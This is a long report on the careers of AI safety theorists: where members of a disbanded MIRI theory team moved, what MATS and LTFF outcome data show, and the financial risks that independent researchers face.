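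According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026), 76.3% of respondents expected AI to make tenure-track jobs harder to get, and 6.9% expected the opposite. These are forecasts by people early in their careers and don't show that universities have cut any posts. Although 81% had thought about changing their plans, only 8% had decided to.

Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would use an AI model to solve the problem first. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was still working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. Independent theorists are more exposed to this than most mathematicians because they post unfinished ideas in public to win grants and get comments, and a problem described precisely enough for a journal is also clear enough to give to a model.

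If many young mathematicians do leave academia, a theorist may face less competition for academic posts but more for positions elsewhere, including places on the theory track at MATS. Most of those leaving will have a doctorate, or part of one, and professors who can write them recommendation letters.

For a theorist who can get a funded place, a PhD is still safer than another series of short grants. But counting on a permanent academic job afterwards is much riskier than it looked even at the start of 2026, particularly in pure mathematics. This favours a computer science department over a mathematics one for theorists who could get into either, since in computer science they could prove theorems and also learn to run experiments with colleagues.

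## Which roles have former theorists moved into?

Vivek Hebbar's theory project at MIRI ended in September 2023, and all six people who worked on it have left some public record of what they did next. By 2026 only one still worked full-time on theory.

| Person | Plan as the project ended | What came next | Latest known role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa | Find problems with faster feedback | Shared interpretability projects, MATS, METR | Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research, at OpenAI |
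| James Lucassen | Work out which safety research was useful | An engineering course, supervising student projects, a government-funded security job | Experimental safety research at the nonprofit Redwood Research |
| Vivek Hebbar | Continue a theoretical direction begun in June | Redwood Research | Experimental safety research at Redwood Research |
| Peter Barnett | Undecided between technical work and policy | Stayed at MIRI | Technical governance research at MIRI |
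| Thomas Larsen | Found a policy advocacy group | Center for AI Policy | Research at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Jeremy Gillen | Practise on similar problems and keep going | Independent research | Independent theory |

Except for Hebbar, each person moved in roughly the direction they had planned. The plans give little information about how long the move took or who helped.

### Experiments and evaluations

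Kwa studied computer science at Caltech and came to MIRI because Hebbar impressed him. In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, he describes the job as a bet on a small chance that Hebbar's work with Nate Soares would lead to something very important. By the end of the year he wanted problems that were "clean in a computer science way and also tractable", and was most excited about interpretability and AI control.

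Kwa started on such problems before he had a new job. In mid-November 2023, *Thomas Kwa's research journal* listed six projects, most of them shared with other researchers. In one, he and the interpretability researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso were studying how KataGo, an AI system that plays Go, plans ahead. They altered it to pick the worst move instead of the best, and the early results looked promising. After about 14 days of work, Kwa looked at the moves and found that the altered system was just playing in one of two corners, which takes no planning. He decided to ban moves near the edge and train it again.

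In another project, Kwa was misled in the opposite direction and doubted a correct result. He was testing a method for finding which connections inside a network carry out a task, using a small network that researchers had already mapped. The known answer had 11 connections and the method found two, so he suspected a bug and wrote more and more tests. Two were enough because the method replaces parts of the network's activity with activity from other inputs, and one of the parts it had left out gave the same output for every valid input, so replacing it made no difference.

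Kwa resolved both problems in just over three weeks. He applied to five MATS mentors that month and was accepted by Garriga-Alonso, who already knew his work, and Alexander Turner, who had earlier done theory on LTFF grants. Buck Shlegeris and one other mentor turned him down.

Kwa continued to do some theory. His LessWrong profile lists posts from May 2023, when he still worked part-time at MIRI, about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once someone optimises for it. According to ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas*, a list of conference papers, this work became a 2024 NeurIPS paper, co-authored with Garriga-Alonso and Drake Thomas. The paper is about a common safeguard in training language models, a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The penalty does not solve the Goodhart problem if the errors in the reward are occasionally enormous.

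Kwa did a work trial at METR and joined around the end of 2024, about 15 months after the MIRI project ended. He was the first of 25 authors on a METR paper that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete. An employer who had never heard of agent foundations could quickly understand that result.

### A leading AI company

Evan Hubinger moved from MIRI to a leading AI company much faster than Kwa, who took almost three years. In early 2023, after three years as a research fellow at MIRI, Hubinger announced a move to Anthropic starting the following week.

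Hubinger had been at OpenAI before joining MIRI and had just collaborated with Anthropic on a paper. Hubinger was also the first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a widely read 2019 paper on how a trained system might end up with goals of its own. A company considering Hubinger could look at all of this work.

Hubinger explained that language models were becoming "quite scary" and that it would be valuable to be closer to the action. Hubinger also wrote in the announcement of having nothing in particular against MIRI and not having substantially changed any beliefs about AI safety. Hubinger planned to split time between theoretical and experimental work, expecting that being closer to current models would help with both, and kept a research associate's title at MIRI.

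This shows that a theorist could move to a frontier lab without renouncing theory, at least in 2023. It is weak evidence about how an applicant with only forum posts would fare.

Kwa moved to OpenAI in the summer of 2026, after about 1.7 years at METR, to measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He wrote that he wanted to tell the world whether this was imminent, and that he thought he could model it better at OpenAI. He went through seven interviews, but he already knew the recruiting manager from effective altruism circles at Stanford.

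The day before he started at OpenAI, Kwa wrote that the company lacked the strategic awareness and thoughtfulness it would need to build superhuman AI responsibly. He thought his own work could easily do more harm than good if his team could not publish something meaningful within four to six months, and in that case he would probably quit or transfer. He advised the average research engineer who wanted to do good to choose METR over OpenAI or Anthropic.

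Many of the replies were hostile. One critic argued that a detailed model of self-improvement would mainly help OpenAI achieve it, and that legislators who wanted to ban it would need only a much cruder one. Another thought Kwa would convince sceptical colleagues that self-improvement was close, and that they would then race harder. A third urged him, as a friend, to quit. Kwa answered that the whole benefit depended on what he could learn from OpenAI's data, and that he could leave early if the data looked unhelpful. In September he posted a link to an article OpenAI had published on research acceleration.

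Disputes like this matter practically to theorists because most of their referees work in AI safety, and some of those referees strongly disapprove of work at AI companies. Kwa could risk annoying a few of them because he had a well-known paper and a recent employer. Someone with only forum contacts would risk a larger share of their career capital.

### Government-funded security research

Lucassen had also worked full-time on Hebbar's project, as a contractor, and came away very confused. MIRI's traditional view was that its research was hard and unpleasant, but that nobody else's had a real chance of making AI safe. After a year there, Lucassen agreed that the research was hard and unpleasant, but wasn't convinced that everyone else's had no real chance.

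Lucassen planned to settle the question by reading, thinking and talking to people, with a firm deadline at the end of September 2023. When the deadline came, Lucassen still didn't know what to do next but felt that a little more thinking would be enough, and continued for two more months without setting a new deadline. During that time, Lucassen mapped out disagreements and wrote imaginary dialogues but got less and less done. Lucassen became too embarrassed about the lack of progress to want to talk to anyone, and started to dread sitting down at a desk.

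Lucassen got out by no longer trying to decide which research mattered before learning the skills for it, and instead learning whatever skills someone was offering to teach. Most of the available mentoring was in experimental work, so Lucassen applied for that.

In January 2024 Lucassen went to London for ARENA, a machine learning engineering course for people who want to work on AI safety, and was soon happily working at least ten hours a day. Lucassen became a better engineer, but getting unstuck mattered at least as much. Some half-formed ideas became usable when Lucassen explained them to other participants. Then a researcher at Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had staff in the same office, offered to spend a weekend helping to build a first version of an experiment, which worked well enough to suggest obvious next steps. Lucassen's choice between MIRI's style of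 research and other kinds depended on a belief that the experiment was meant to test, and Lucassen made more progress on that question in the weekend than in three months of thinking about it.

Lucassen then turned the experiment into a project for SPAR, a programme in which mentors lead small teams of less experienced researchers for about three months. Writing the proposal took a few hours and attracted enough applicants for Lucassen to pick four capable people. Managing the team was harder. Lucassen first tried to have them finish one result before starting the next, to avoid ending up with three experiments that were each 80% complete, but this left people with too little to do. Lucassen also avoided questions that might have meant abandoning weeks of work. After months of rumination, Lucassen had "a bit of an allergy" to sitting down and thinking, even though thinking is a large part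 of a mentor's job.

The team also lost a lot of time because language models are sensitive to prompt wording. Lucassen wanted a single number that described how a model plans, but small changes in wording could alter the measurements, which made them hard to trust. In a second round of SPAR that summer, Lucassen gave each person a separate part of the project from the start and tracked the next milestone more closely. Lucassen thought the management had improved significantly. The two part-time projects gave Lucassen management experience, which AI safety employers say they find hard to hire.

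During the second round, Lucassen got a job as an AI security researcher at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research centre funded mostly by the US Department of Defense. Lucassen joined a small team that helps the government prepare for security incidents involving AI, and expected to stay because it was a good place to build skills and the team's work might soon be very important. Secrecy was a drawback, as it had been at MIRI, because Lucassen could say almost nothing in public about the work.

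Lucassen moved into that job less than a year after the MIRI contract ended. A researcher with 18 days of savings would have needed another source of money to spend three months stuck and then take a course. Lucassen thought the year had been much messier than necessary and attributed some of what went well to luck.

Lucassen has since moved again. The MATS profiles *James Lucassen* and *Vivek Hebbar* list both researchers as working at Redwood Research, with the same interests, including AI control and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. Two of the six former teammates are therefore colleagues again, at an organisation run by Shlegeris, the former MIRI employee who pointed out many problems with their project.

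Hebbar's path there is less well documented. Hebbar's LessWrong page, *Vivek Hebbar*, shows no posts between May 2023 and June 2024, and then several posts on AI control from April 2025. Hebbar evidently kept some interest in theory while working in an experimental job, posting in early 2026 about causation and about how to add precision to functional decision theory, which Soares and Benjamin Levinstein had defended in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

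### Technical governance

Barnett changed subject while staying with the same employer. According to MIRI's page *Peter Barnett*, he had a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago, had published research in quantum optics and quantum fluids, and had worked on reward learning at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He was also in MATS's first cohort, in 2022, according to its profile *Peter Barnett*.

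As Hebbar's project ended, Barnett was trying to work out what he believed. He thought the team had partly understood Soares's picture of alignment, and that if the picture was right, very little other technical research would help. But he wondered whether the technical problem was too hard on that view, so that people who held it should turn to communication and politics instead. He was more optimistic than MIRI's leaders about persuading other researchers, and thought that someone who was right should be able to convince people.

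His employer, MIRI, was moving in the same direction. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research, partly to give technical work more time. Lisa Thiergart, then MIRI's research manager, founded a technical governance team in February 2024, about five months after Hebbar's project ended. MIRI lists Barnett as a founding researcher on the team. He has worked on what regulators can and can't learn from evaluations of AI systems, and on plans for preventing catastrophe.

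Barnett's knowledge of how alignment proposals fail is useful in that job, since a regulator who relies on a safety test needs to know how its results could be misleading. He also didn't have to persuade an outside employer to hire him. When MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations researchers that June, he was already doing work that MIRI wanted to expand.

Evan R. Murphy took a less direct route into governance. Murphy's biography, *Evan R Murphy*, describes 11 years as a software engineer at Google and various startups before AI safety. Murphy then did independent alignment research, and by May 2023 was also giving technical help to a group writing a risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. By February 2025, Murphy was a technical researcher for the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley. Murphy's interests ranged from making confused concepts precise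 to interpretability, so this is only partly an example of a theorist changing roles.

Murphy's case also shows that a university role can come without funding. On LessWrong, Murphy lists the Berkeley role and, in the same profile update, describes the work as self-funded. Eleven years in software may well have provided the savings for this. A theorist who went straight from college to short grants could perhaps get a similar affiliation but would struggle to support themselves.

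Aaron Scher, also on the governance team, was never mainly a theorist. He got into technical AI safety work in about two years, though his degree was in psychology. According to MIRI, he graduated in 2022, spent a year learning the field and helping it grow, did independent alignment research through MATS in summer 2023, and then managed four SPAR teams working on interpretability and sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. MIRI hired him in July 2024.

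### Founding an organisation

Larsen had two MATS placements, the first with John Wentworth in summer 2022 and the second, which he continued at MIRI, with Soares the following winter. According to MATS's profile *Thomas Larsen*, he also wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety during this time. He left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. According to its staff page, he had also contracted for OpenAI.

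Founders need other people's confidence, even though they don't have to persuade a hiring manager. On his LessWrong page, *Thomas Larsen*, Larsen says he talked to many people in AI governance before launching, partly because he feared the "unilateralist's curse", the danger that when several people independently consider a risky project, the one who overestimates it most will go ahead. He accepted that the organisation might do damage by making political blunders or increasing polarisation over AI. Experienced people in Washington were advising him, but some senior people in the field doubted that the project was a good idea.

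Larsen later joined the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. He has also funded researchers as a guest manager at the LTFF and as a regrantor, someone who gives away a donor's money at their own discretion. On the funding platform Manifund, he put $40,000 towards one theorist's work. He thought the work would probably fail because the agenda was so hard, but it was cheap and neglected, and would be important if it succeeded. Larsen had once done the same kind of work, and the theorist's LessWrong posts, which most employers would ignore, were enough to persuade him.

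Shlegeris made a longer-lasting move into leadership. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science from the Australian National University and experience in research and outreach at MIRI. Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris* dates his experimental alignment work at Redwood to mid-2021, and he is now its chief executive. He was not simply a theorist at MIRI either, and his case is better evidence that running a research organisation doesn't require a research degree than of how a theorist might come to run one.

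### Staying in theory

Gillen had disagreed with Kwa about the value of the year at MIRI, and made the opposite choice. In September 2023 Gillen wanted to stay with the least well-defined problems because so few people worked on them, but worried about getting stuck forever on something intractable. Gillen planned to practise on similar but easier problems, partly to test whether to give up. One idea was a toy world in which an agent has to pursue a goal it can't observe directly, without the designer building in the right concepts.

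Almost three years later, Gillen's LessWrong page, *Jeremy Gillen*, still described independent work on how to identify the concepts an AI system uses to represent the world. Gillen had published more than the MIRI team did together, including a 57-minute essay in January 2024 on why powerful AI would be misaligned by default. Gillen seems to have chosen this work rather than failed to find a way out, although a profile doesn't show how hard it would be to leave now.

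### Leaving the field

Richard Möhn tried for four years to become an alignment researcher and gave up in March 2020, as he describes in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, 2020). He had finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014, with very good grades, and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. His work mixed theory with programming. As a research student in 2016, he experimented with how interruptions affect what an AI system learns, a question closely related to the shutdown problem. Later he wrote programs based on HCH, a theoretical scheme in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves.

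Möhn had funding for nine of the four years' 48 months, all of it from the theorist Paul Christiano. Before that, he supported himself with part-time work. He also wrote one program to persuade a nonprofit to hire him and improved another for an organisation that had already turned him down. He had decided he needed $5,000 a month. After Christiano's funding ended, the LTFF and another fund both rejected his applications.

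He blamed nobody else. In his view, his results weren't obviously good enough for Christiano to keep paying him, and he hadn't got to know anyone who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. He knew more than most young alignment researchers about writing good software and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and research, even after months of private study. He also admitted to wasting time, a problem he got under control only when it was too late.

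Living in Kagoshima made this harder because Möhn rarely met other researchers, and for family reasons he did not want to move. The AI Safety Camp in Toronto, a programme where beginners do research in teams, accepted him for early 2020 and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May.

He could have gone back to part-time work and filled the gaps, but after four years of doing what he thought he should, he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He found software satisfying because he could tell when it worked, whereas he always doubted whether his research was useful. He considered spending three months on machine learning and applying for engineering jobs that might lead back to alignment. But the pandemic had begun and he disliked risking his income, so he looked for an ordinary software job as soon as possible and found one.

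Möhn kept revising his explanation of what had gone wrong. Two weeks after the original post, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was aiming for results and a job from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. In December 2020 he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each project built on the last. That area might even have been programming language theory, which already interested him, instead of machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. In May 2021 he added that staying in one area would also have let him build relationships with its researchers.

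A commenter suspected that, for most people, going straight into an AI safety team would have about the same overall impact as first working for a year or two as a machine learning engineer elsewhere. The commenter therefore thought it very limiting to apply only to alignment organisations. Möhn agreed and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea. He added that each application had taken him up to a week, which badly distracted him from research.

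Möhn later returned to AI safety as an operations associate at Ashgro, according to his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Richard Möhn*, which still places him in Kagoshima. Ashgro handles accounting, grants and staff administration for AI safety projects and provides a charity through which they can receive money. In 2020, he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to do research remotely, but he also listed operations among the things he found fun.

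Another commenter was away for much longer. They had followed alignment closely in the early 2000s, decided around 2005 that they weren't cut out for it, and began a doctorate. They left the doctorate in 2011 because they needed a better-paid job, and became a software engineer, which gave them confidence as well as money. In 2017 they realized they had something to contribute after all and took up alignment research again, unpaid. Because they kept their software job, they didn't need grants, but they had only their spare time for research.

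### What the moves have in common

Most of the people who found research jobs had a technical degree or years of engineering experience, but so did Möhn. His degree was in the same subject as Kwa's and Shlegeris's, and he had more professional experience than most newcomers. A technical background may have been necessary for some of these jobs, but it wasn't enough.

Between theory and their new jobs, Kwa and Lucassen both spent months on experiments alongside people who already knew how to run them, and Scher took a similar route. A programme gave each of them a deadline and a project that someone else could look at. Möhn, by contrast, did most of his projects alone and changed subject several times, and lack of money kept him from the one programme that might have brought him into a team.

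Several of these moves also involved people who could vouch for the candidate. Garriga-Alonso was already working with Kwa when he accepted him for MATS, METR had Kwa do a trial, and Anthropic had written a paper with Hubinger. Barnett's employer had seen his work for more than a year. This fits what hiring managers told MATS about trusting people who have worked with a candidate. But these connections didn't always help. Shlegeris turned Kwa down even though he had discussed the MIRI team's research with them. Lucassen seems to have got the security job without help from former colleagues.

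None of this proves that the programmes caused the moves, because MATS chooses people it expects to do well, and some of them would have found jobs anyway. Timing matters too, since Möhn gave up two years before the first MATS cohort and more than a year before Shlegeris began experimental work at Redwood. If Möhn had started in 2022 with the same degree and habits, he might have joined a programme, found a mentor and written a positive account of it. The MIRI team might also have done much worse if it had been in the same position in 2018.

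People's own accounts are the best available evidence of why they wanted to move, but weaker evidence of why they succeeded or failed. Möhn changed his diagnosis at least twice in fourteen months, and each version sounded plausible. Successful people have less reason to revise their explanations. Almost none of these accounts include the employer's side, so nobody outside METR knows whether it hired Kwa for his interpretability work, his theorems or the impression he made during the trial.

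The people in these cases are also unusual. MIRI had selected all six members of Hebbar's team, and its name meant a good deal to their next employers in AI safety. Two well-known people had already mentored Larsen. Someone who had spent the same year alone on a $30,000 grant would have applied for the same jobs without MIRI's name or any teammates.

None of the examples here is a theorist without a degree. Among those who found a research job, Scher comes closest, with a degree in an unrelated subject. He had held a fellowship and worked on four research teams before MIRI hired him. A self-taught theorist could follow the same steps, but would first have to persuade a programme to accept them, probably with their writing.

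## How often do these moves succeed?

Nobody seems to have tracked the careers of conceptual theorists as a group. The closest evidence comes from surveys of former fellows, a dataset of LinkedIn profiles and a follow-up of grant recipients, none of which separates theorists from everyone else.

The closest thing to a cohort of theorists is the five participants in Refine, an incubator that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022 to produce conceptual researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives their status within weeks of the end. Two were pursuing their own research bets, one was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment. The organiser counted zero successes out of five, because even the two developed bets were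 close to established approaches. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme.

MATS counts independent alignment research as a good outcome for its alumni, and by that standard two or three of the five succeeded. A theorist can't learn much about finding a job from either score. A reader asked whether anyone had statistics on other programmes designed to produce conceptual researchers, and the organiser didn't know of any.

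### What the larger studies counted

Around the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. Later that year, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 people who had stayed for a four-month extension in spring 2024. Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS.

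| People studied | Number traced | What counted as working in AI safety | Share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four MATS programmes | 72 of about 157 | Respondents chose "alignment/control" or independent alignment research | 78% | 36–90% |
| Participants in the spring 2024 MATS extension | 18 of 36 | Full-time work on AI safety, including independent research | 61% | 31–81% |
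| Fellows of nine programmes | 647, perhaps a third to a half of the total | Clay's own judgement, helped by AI tools | About 80% | 27–93% |

The last column shows the lowest and highest the share could be, depending on whether none or all of the people the researchers missed worked in AI safety.

The definitions are loose. MATS let alumni classify themselves, and people on safety teams at AI companies generally chose alignment, though some chose capabilities as well. Three alumni chose capabilities, two of whom replied too late to be included in the percentages. According to MATS, two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one of them also on alignment, and the third was at a startup incubator, working on companies meant to improve safety. Someone else with the same job could easily have chosen a different category. Clay worked quickly and calls the 80% figure directional.

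MATS's 2025 alumni survey classified its 123 respondents by the type of employer they reported, but the results are hard to use. MATS's summary gives the share working at AI safety nonprofits or companies as 50% to 80% or more, while its table, which covers 106 respondents, shows 83% to 100% of each cohort at a safety organisation. The table also lists every member of the latest cohort at a leading AI company and 94% of them at a safety organisation, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the data were miscoded. MATS treats the results of this voluntary survey as an upper bound.

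### The people who did not reply

Non-response could change the 2024 result a great deal. If the 72 respondents were 46% of those eligible, there were about 157 eligible alumni, and 85 of them didn't reply. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were in the field. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 had stayed in the field, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them had.

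Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as those who did to be doing alignment work, about 33 of them would be doing it, and the overall share would be 57%. This is only an illustration, but 57% is just as consistent with the survey as 78%.

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, though a busy researcher at an AI company might ignore one too. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* offers a rare chance to compare survey replies with career histories. The camp's organisers commissioned it, and one of Arb's founders was a former participant. Arb surveyed people from every camp and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from three of the camps, without relying on them to reply.

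In the survey, 4 of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Among the 101, Arb judged that 8 (8%) had plausibly changed direction because of it. Response bias may not explain the whole gap, because the survey relies on people's opinions while Arb's judgments rely mainly on their publications. Arb also calculated that if the camp hadn't been pivotal for anyone who failed to reply, the survey figure would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

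Publication records give a more mixed picture of MATS alumni. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker independent of the alumni survey. In the summer 2024 cohort and its extension, 57 of 75 tracked fellows (76%) had published since the programme. Of the 23 who answered the 2025 survey, 17 (74%) had published, so the respondents look fairly typical. But in the previous cohort, all ten respondents had published, compared with 33 of the 51 tracked fellows (65%). The tracker figures are also several months newer, so fellows had more time to publish.

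LinkedIn data is also incomplete, because Clay could include only people who mentioned a fellowship on their profile. A commenter pointed out that Clay had found 218 MATS profiles when MATS claimed 446 alumni. Some of the missing people might be senior researchers who had removed MATS to avoid unwanted messages, but the commenter thought it more likely that they had left for other fields, where MATS is less recognisable.

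### Is independent research a success?

For a theorist who wants a way out, the biggest problem with the 78% is that it includes the 29% who were researching independently. MATS exists to produce alignment researchers, so it makes sense for MATS to count them. But someone who can't get hired and is living on a six-month grant would also count as a success, which hides the outcome an independent theorist is worried about.

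About 35 of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control. If only they count as successes, the share falls to 49%, and it could be anywhere from 22% to 76% once non-respondents are included. This measure is too strict, because some people choose to work independently, as Jeremy Gillen apparently did. To identify them, MATS would have had to ask independent researchers whether they had looked for jobs.

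A few of the survey comments suggest that some respondents had struggled to find stable work in alignment. One had been applying for years to any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Salaried jobs were not always secure either. One respondent described doing a form of agent foundations with MIRI's team, and MIRI parted with that team in June 2024, around the time of the survey. The survey's percentages presumably count that respondent as employed in alignment.

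In the survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. This is the closest figure in any of these studies to a success rate for attempted moves, but it leaves out applicants who were rejected in the first round, where people with unfamiliar records are probably most likely to be rejected.

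The follow-up of the spring 2024 extension is smaller but more detailed. Of the 18 people MATS reached about five months after the extension ended, 11 were working full-time on AI safety and four more were doing some related work. Six were independent researchers and four were pursuing a PhD. MATS first reports only one person at a technical safety organisation, though elsewhere in the same document it says about 17%, or three people, had found work at established organisations. Most participants had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a company, in a technical job outside safety.

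Three of the 18 were unemployed, even though MATS counted any paid position in a company, a university or another programme as employment. They had got into MATS and then into the extension, so they weren't weak candidates by the field's usual standards. The extension required a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan, and it turned down 14 of its 50 applicants. MATS said common causes included a lack of backup plans, gaps in skills and the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into industry.

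The 17% unemployment figure is a very rough estimate because it is based on so few people. If the other 18 participants all had jobs, the true figure was 8%, and if none did, it was 58%. Five months is also a short time to find work. Thomas Kwa took about 15 months to get from MIRI to METR, so some of the three may well have found something later.

### Would theorists do as well?

Even a perfect survey of MATS alumni would be a poor guide for most theorists, because MATS is highly selective and gives its fellows mentors and references that someone working alone may lack.

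Most fellows also do experiments. MATS found that 52% of final presentations in its winter 2023–24 programme were on interpretability alone. In a LessWrong discussion titled *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a member of the MATS team described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. The team member was confident that MATS was getting better at placing researchers in safety roles, but said most of those researchers were Iterators.

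An average can therefore look good while theorists do badly. Imagine 100 fellows, of whom 15 are theorists. If 73 of the 85 experimenters and only 7 of the 15 theorists find jobs, the programme can report an 80% success rate even though the rate for theorists is 47%. These numbers are invented, but the published surveys don't rule them out, because none reports outcomes by type of research.

Clay's dataset might partly answer this, since it includes 31 profiles from PIBBSS, a fellowship aimed at experienced researchers, which Refine's organiser credited with spending significant time on conceptual alignment. But Clay hasn't published the share of those 31 who still work in AI safety. Clay reports that 72 of all the fellows (11%) went on to another fellowship. A commenter wondered how many of them did it mainly for the money. For those fellows, a second fellowship may look like progress but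 just be another short grant.

First-person accounts also have survivorship bias. People who found good jobs have an audience and a pleasant story to tell, while posts about giving up, like Richard Möhn's, are unusual. Five of the six people on Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI moved into other AI safety jobs, but 83% would be a poor estimate of anyone else's chances because MIRI had chosen all six.

The success rate is probably inflated by who was admitted, who responded, survivorship bias and the shortage of theorists in the cohorts. An unaffiliated theorist's odds are therefore likely worse than 78%, though nobody can say how much worse.

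### Following the grants

A funder's records are a better place to start than a fellowship's alumni, because they include people who worked alone and then dropped out of sight. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up 23 grants from two LTFF rounds at least two years after they were made:

| Outcome | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
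| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected, and the figure would rise to 74% if all six grants with unknown outcomes did too. Sempere rated projects, though, and a successful project can still leave its author without an income. The grants also included non-research projects, such as YouTube videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere did not report the research grants separately.

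The unknowns are especially relevant to theorists. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information online as a sign of failure, but followed up on some of these grants and learned that a few people had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. An employer who searches for a theorist's name might draw the same wrong conclusion and not follow up.

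Sempere kept the individual assessments private, partly because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That was considerate, but it is one reason failures in this field are so hard to count.

### A study that would answer the question

Researchers could start with every theory grant that the LTFF and similar funders made in 2021 and 2022. They would use the original applications to decide which ones were for theory, before looking up what the recipients did next. Otherwise they might forget that a successful experimenter had started as a theorist, or count as theorists only the people who never left theory.

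They would then record each person's position two and five years after the grant. They would need separate categories for salaried theory, experimental work, governance, a doctorate, funded independent research, unfunded independent research, a job outside the field and unemployment. The researchers should also ask people how long they had gone without income and whether they had tried to leave. Public profiles would cover many grantees, and mutual contacts could help find others who don't answer emails. People who received grants in 2021 have reached or nearly reached the five-year mark.

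This would show how often funded theorists find other work. To learn whether the grant helped or harmed their prospects, the researchers would also need to follow applicants who narrowly missed out. The LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022, so researchers could compare people whose 2022 grants would have failed the new bar with people who sent in similar applications in 2023 and were rejected. The job market changed between the two years, so applicants who narrowly missed out in the same round would be a better comparison for rounds where the fund still has its scores.

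The samples would be small. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other found a salaried job. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 21 points, so the study could easily miss it. With 100 in each, the margin would be about 14 points. Reaching 100 would probably mean combining several funders and more than two years of grants. The funders would also need permission from rejected applicants, who submitted their plans to get money and never agreed to be studied.

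MATS could run a smaller version more easily. It recorded which tracks people applied for in summer 2026, and it already links alumni's publications to their applications. The 39 theory applicants whom mentors ranked that summer but who got no offer could serve as a comparison group, though MATS would need to check which of the successful applicants actually did theory. The team member in the LessWrong discussion has suggested a long-term study comparing training programmes, including PIBBSS. If MATS started with the 2026 applicants, it would have two-year results in 2028 and five-year results in 2031.

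## How can a theorist keep a way out, and what does it cost the research?

Until someone runs such a study, theorists have to plan without knowing their odds. Funders don't know the odds either, but they can accept that more easily because they back many projects, while a researcher has only one career. The LTFF made about 250 grants worth some $10 million in 2022 (Zhang, 2023, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*), and a few very good projects could have justified all the ones that failed. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, describes the money from its new AI fund as "tolerant of failure".

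### Who pays for a failed project

Suppose a funder gives 100 researchers $60,000 each for a year. Each project has a 5% chance of a result that the funder would have paid $3 million for, and otherwise produces nothing. The average grant is worth $150,000, two and a half times its cost. The funder has a 96% chance of at least two successes, which would justify the $6 million spent.

One of the researchers could have earned $100,000 that year as an engineer, so the grant year costs them $40,000 in pay. If the project fails, they spend six months finding a job and lose another $50,000. If it succeeds, it leads to a post worth an extra $200,000 over the following years. The researcher has a 95% chance of ending up $90,000 worse off and a 5% chance of ending up $160,000 better off, which is an average loss of $77,500.

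These numbers are invented and count only money, and many theorists would accept a loss for a chance to make AI safer. But the funder and the researcher can agree completely about the science and still disagree about whether the researcher should do the project. The grant plus the researcher's average loss comes to $137,500, which is still less than $150,000, so the funder could cover the loss and come out slightly ahead, though it isn't obliged to.

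How much salary a researcher gives up depends on what other work they could have found. One LTFF manager argued that employers avoid unpredictable candidates because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. Someone whom no employer would risk hiring gives up no engineering salary. People with good jobs have more to lose, and funders miss out on some of them. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argues that many people at technology companies worry about AI and would join a safety organisation, but wouldn't take the risk of independent research.

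Longer grants would help. A two-year grant like Vanessa Kosoy's saves a researcher the three renewals needed with six-month grants, but the funder has to commit more money before seeing any results. In a 2023 forum discussion, a donor wanted the LTFF to make shorter initial grants, paying for part of each project immediately and deciding on the rest three months later, when the fund expected to have more money. The donor preferred funding 14 researchers this way to funding 10 in full. A fund manager replied that a 12-month grant was already "quite rough" for an independent researcher, and that many people on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs.

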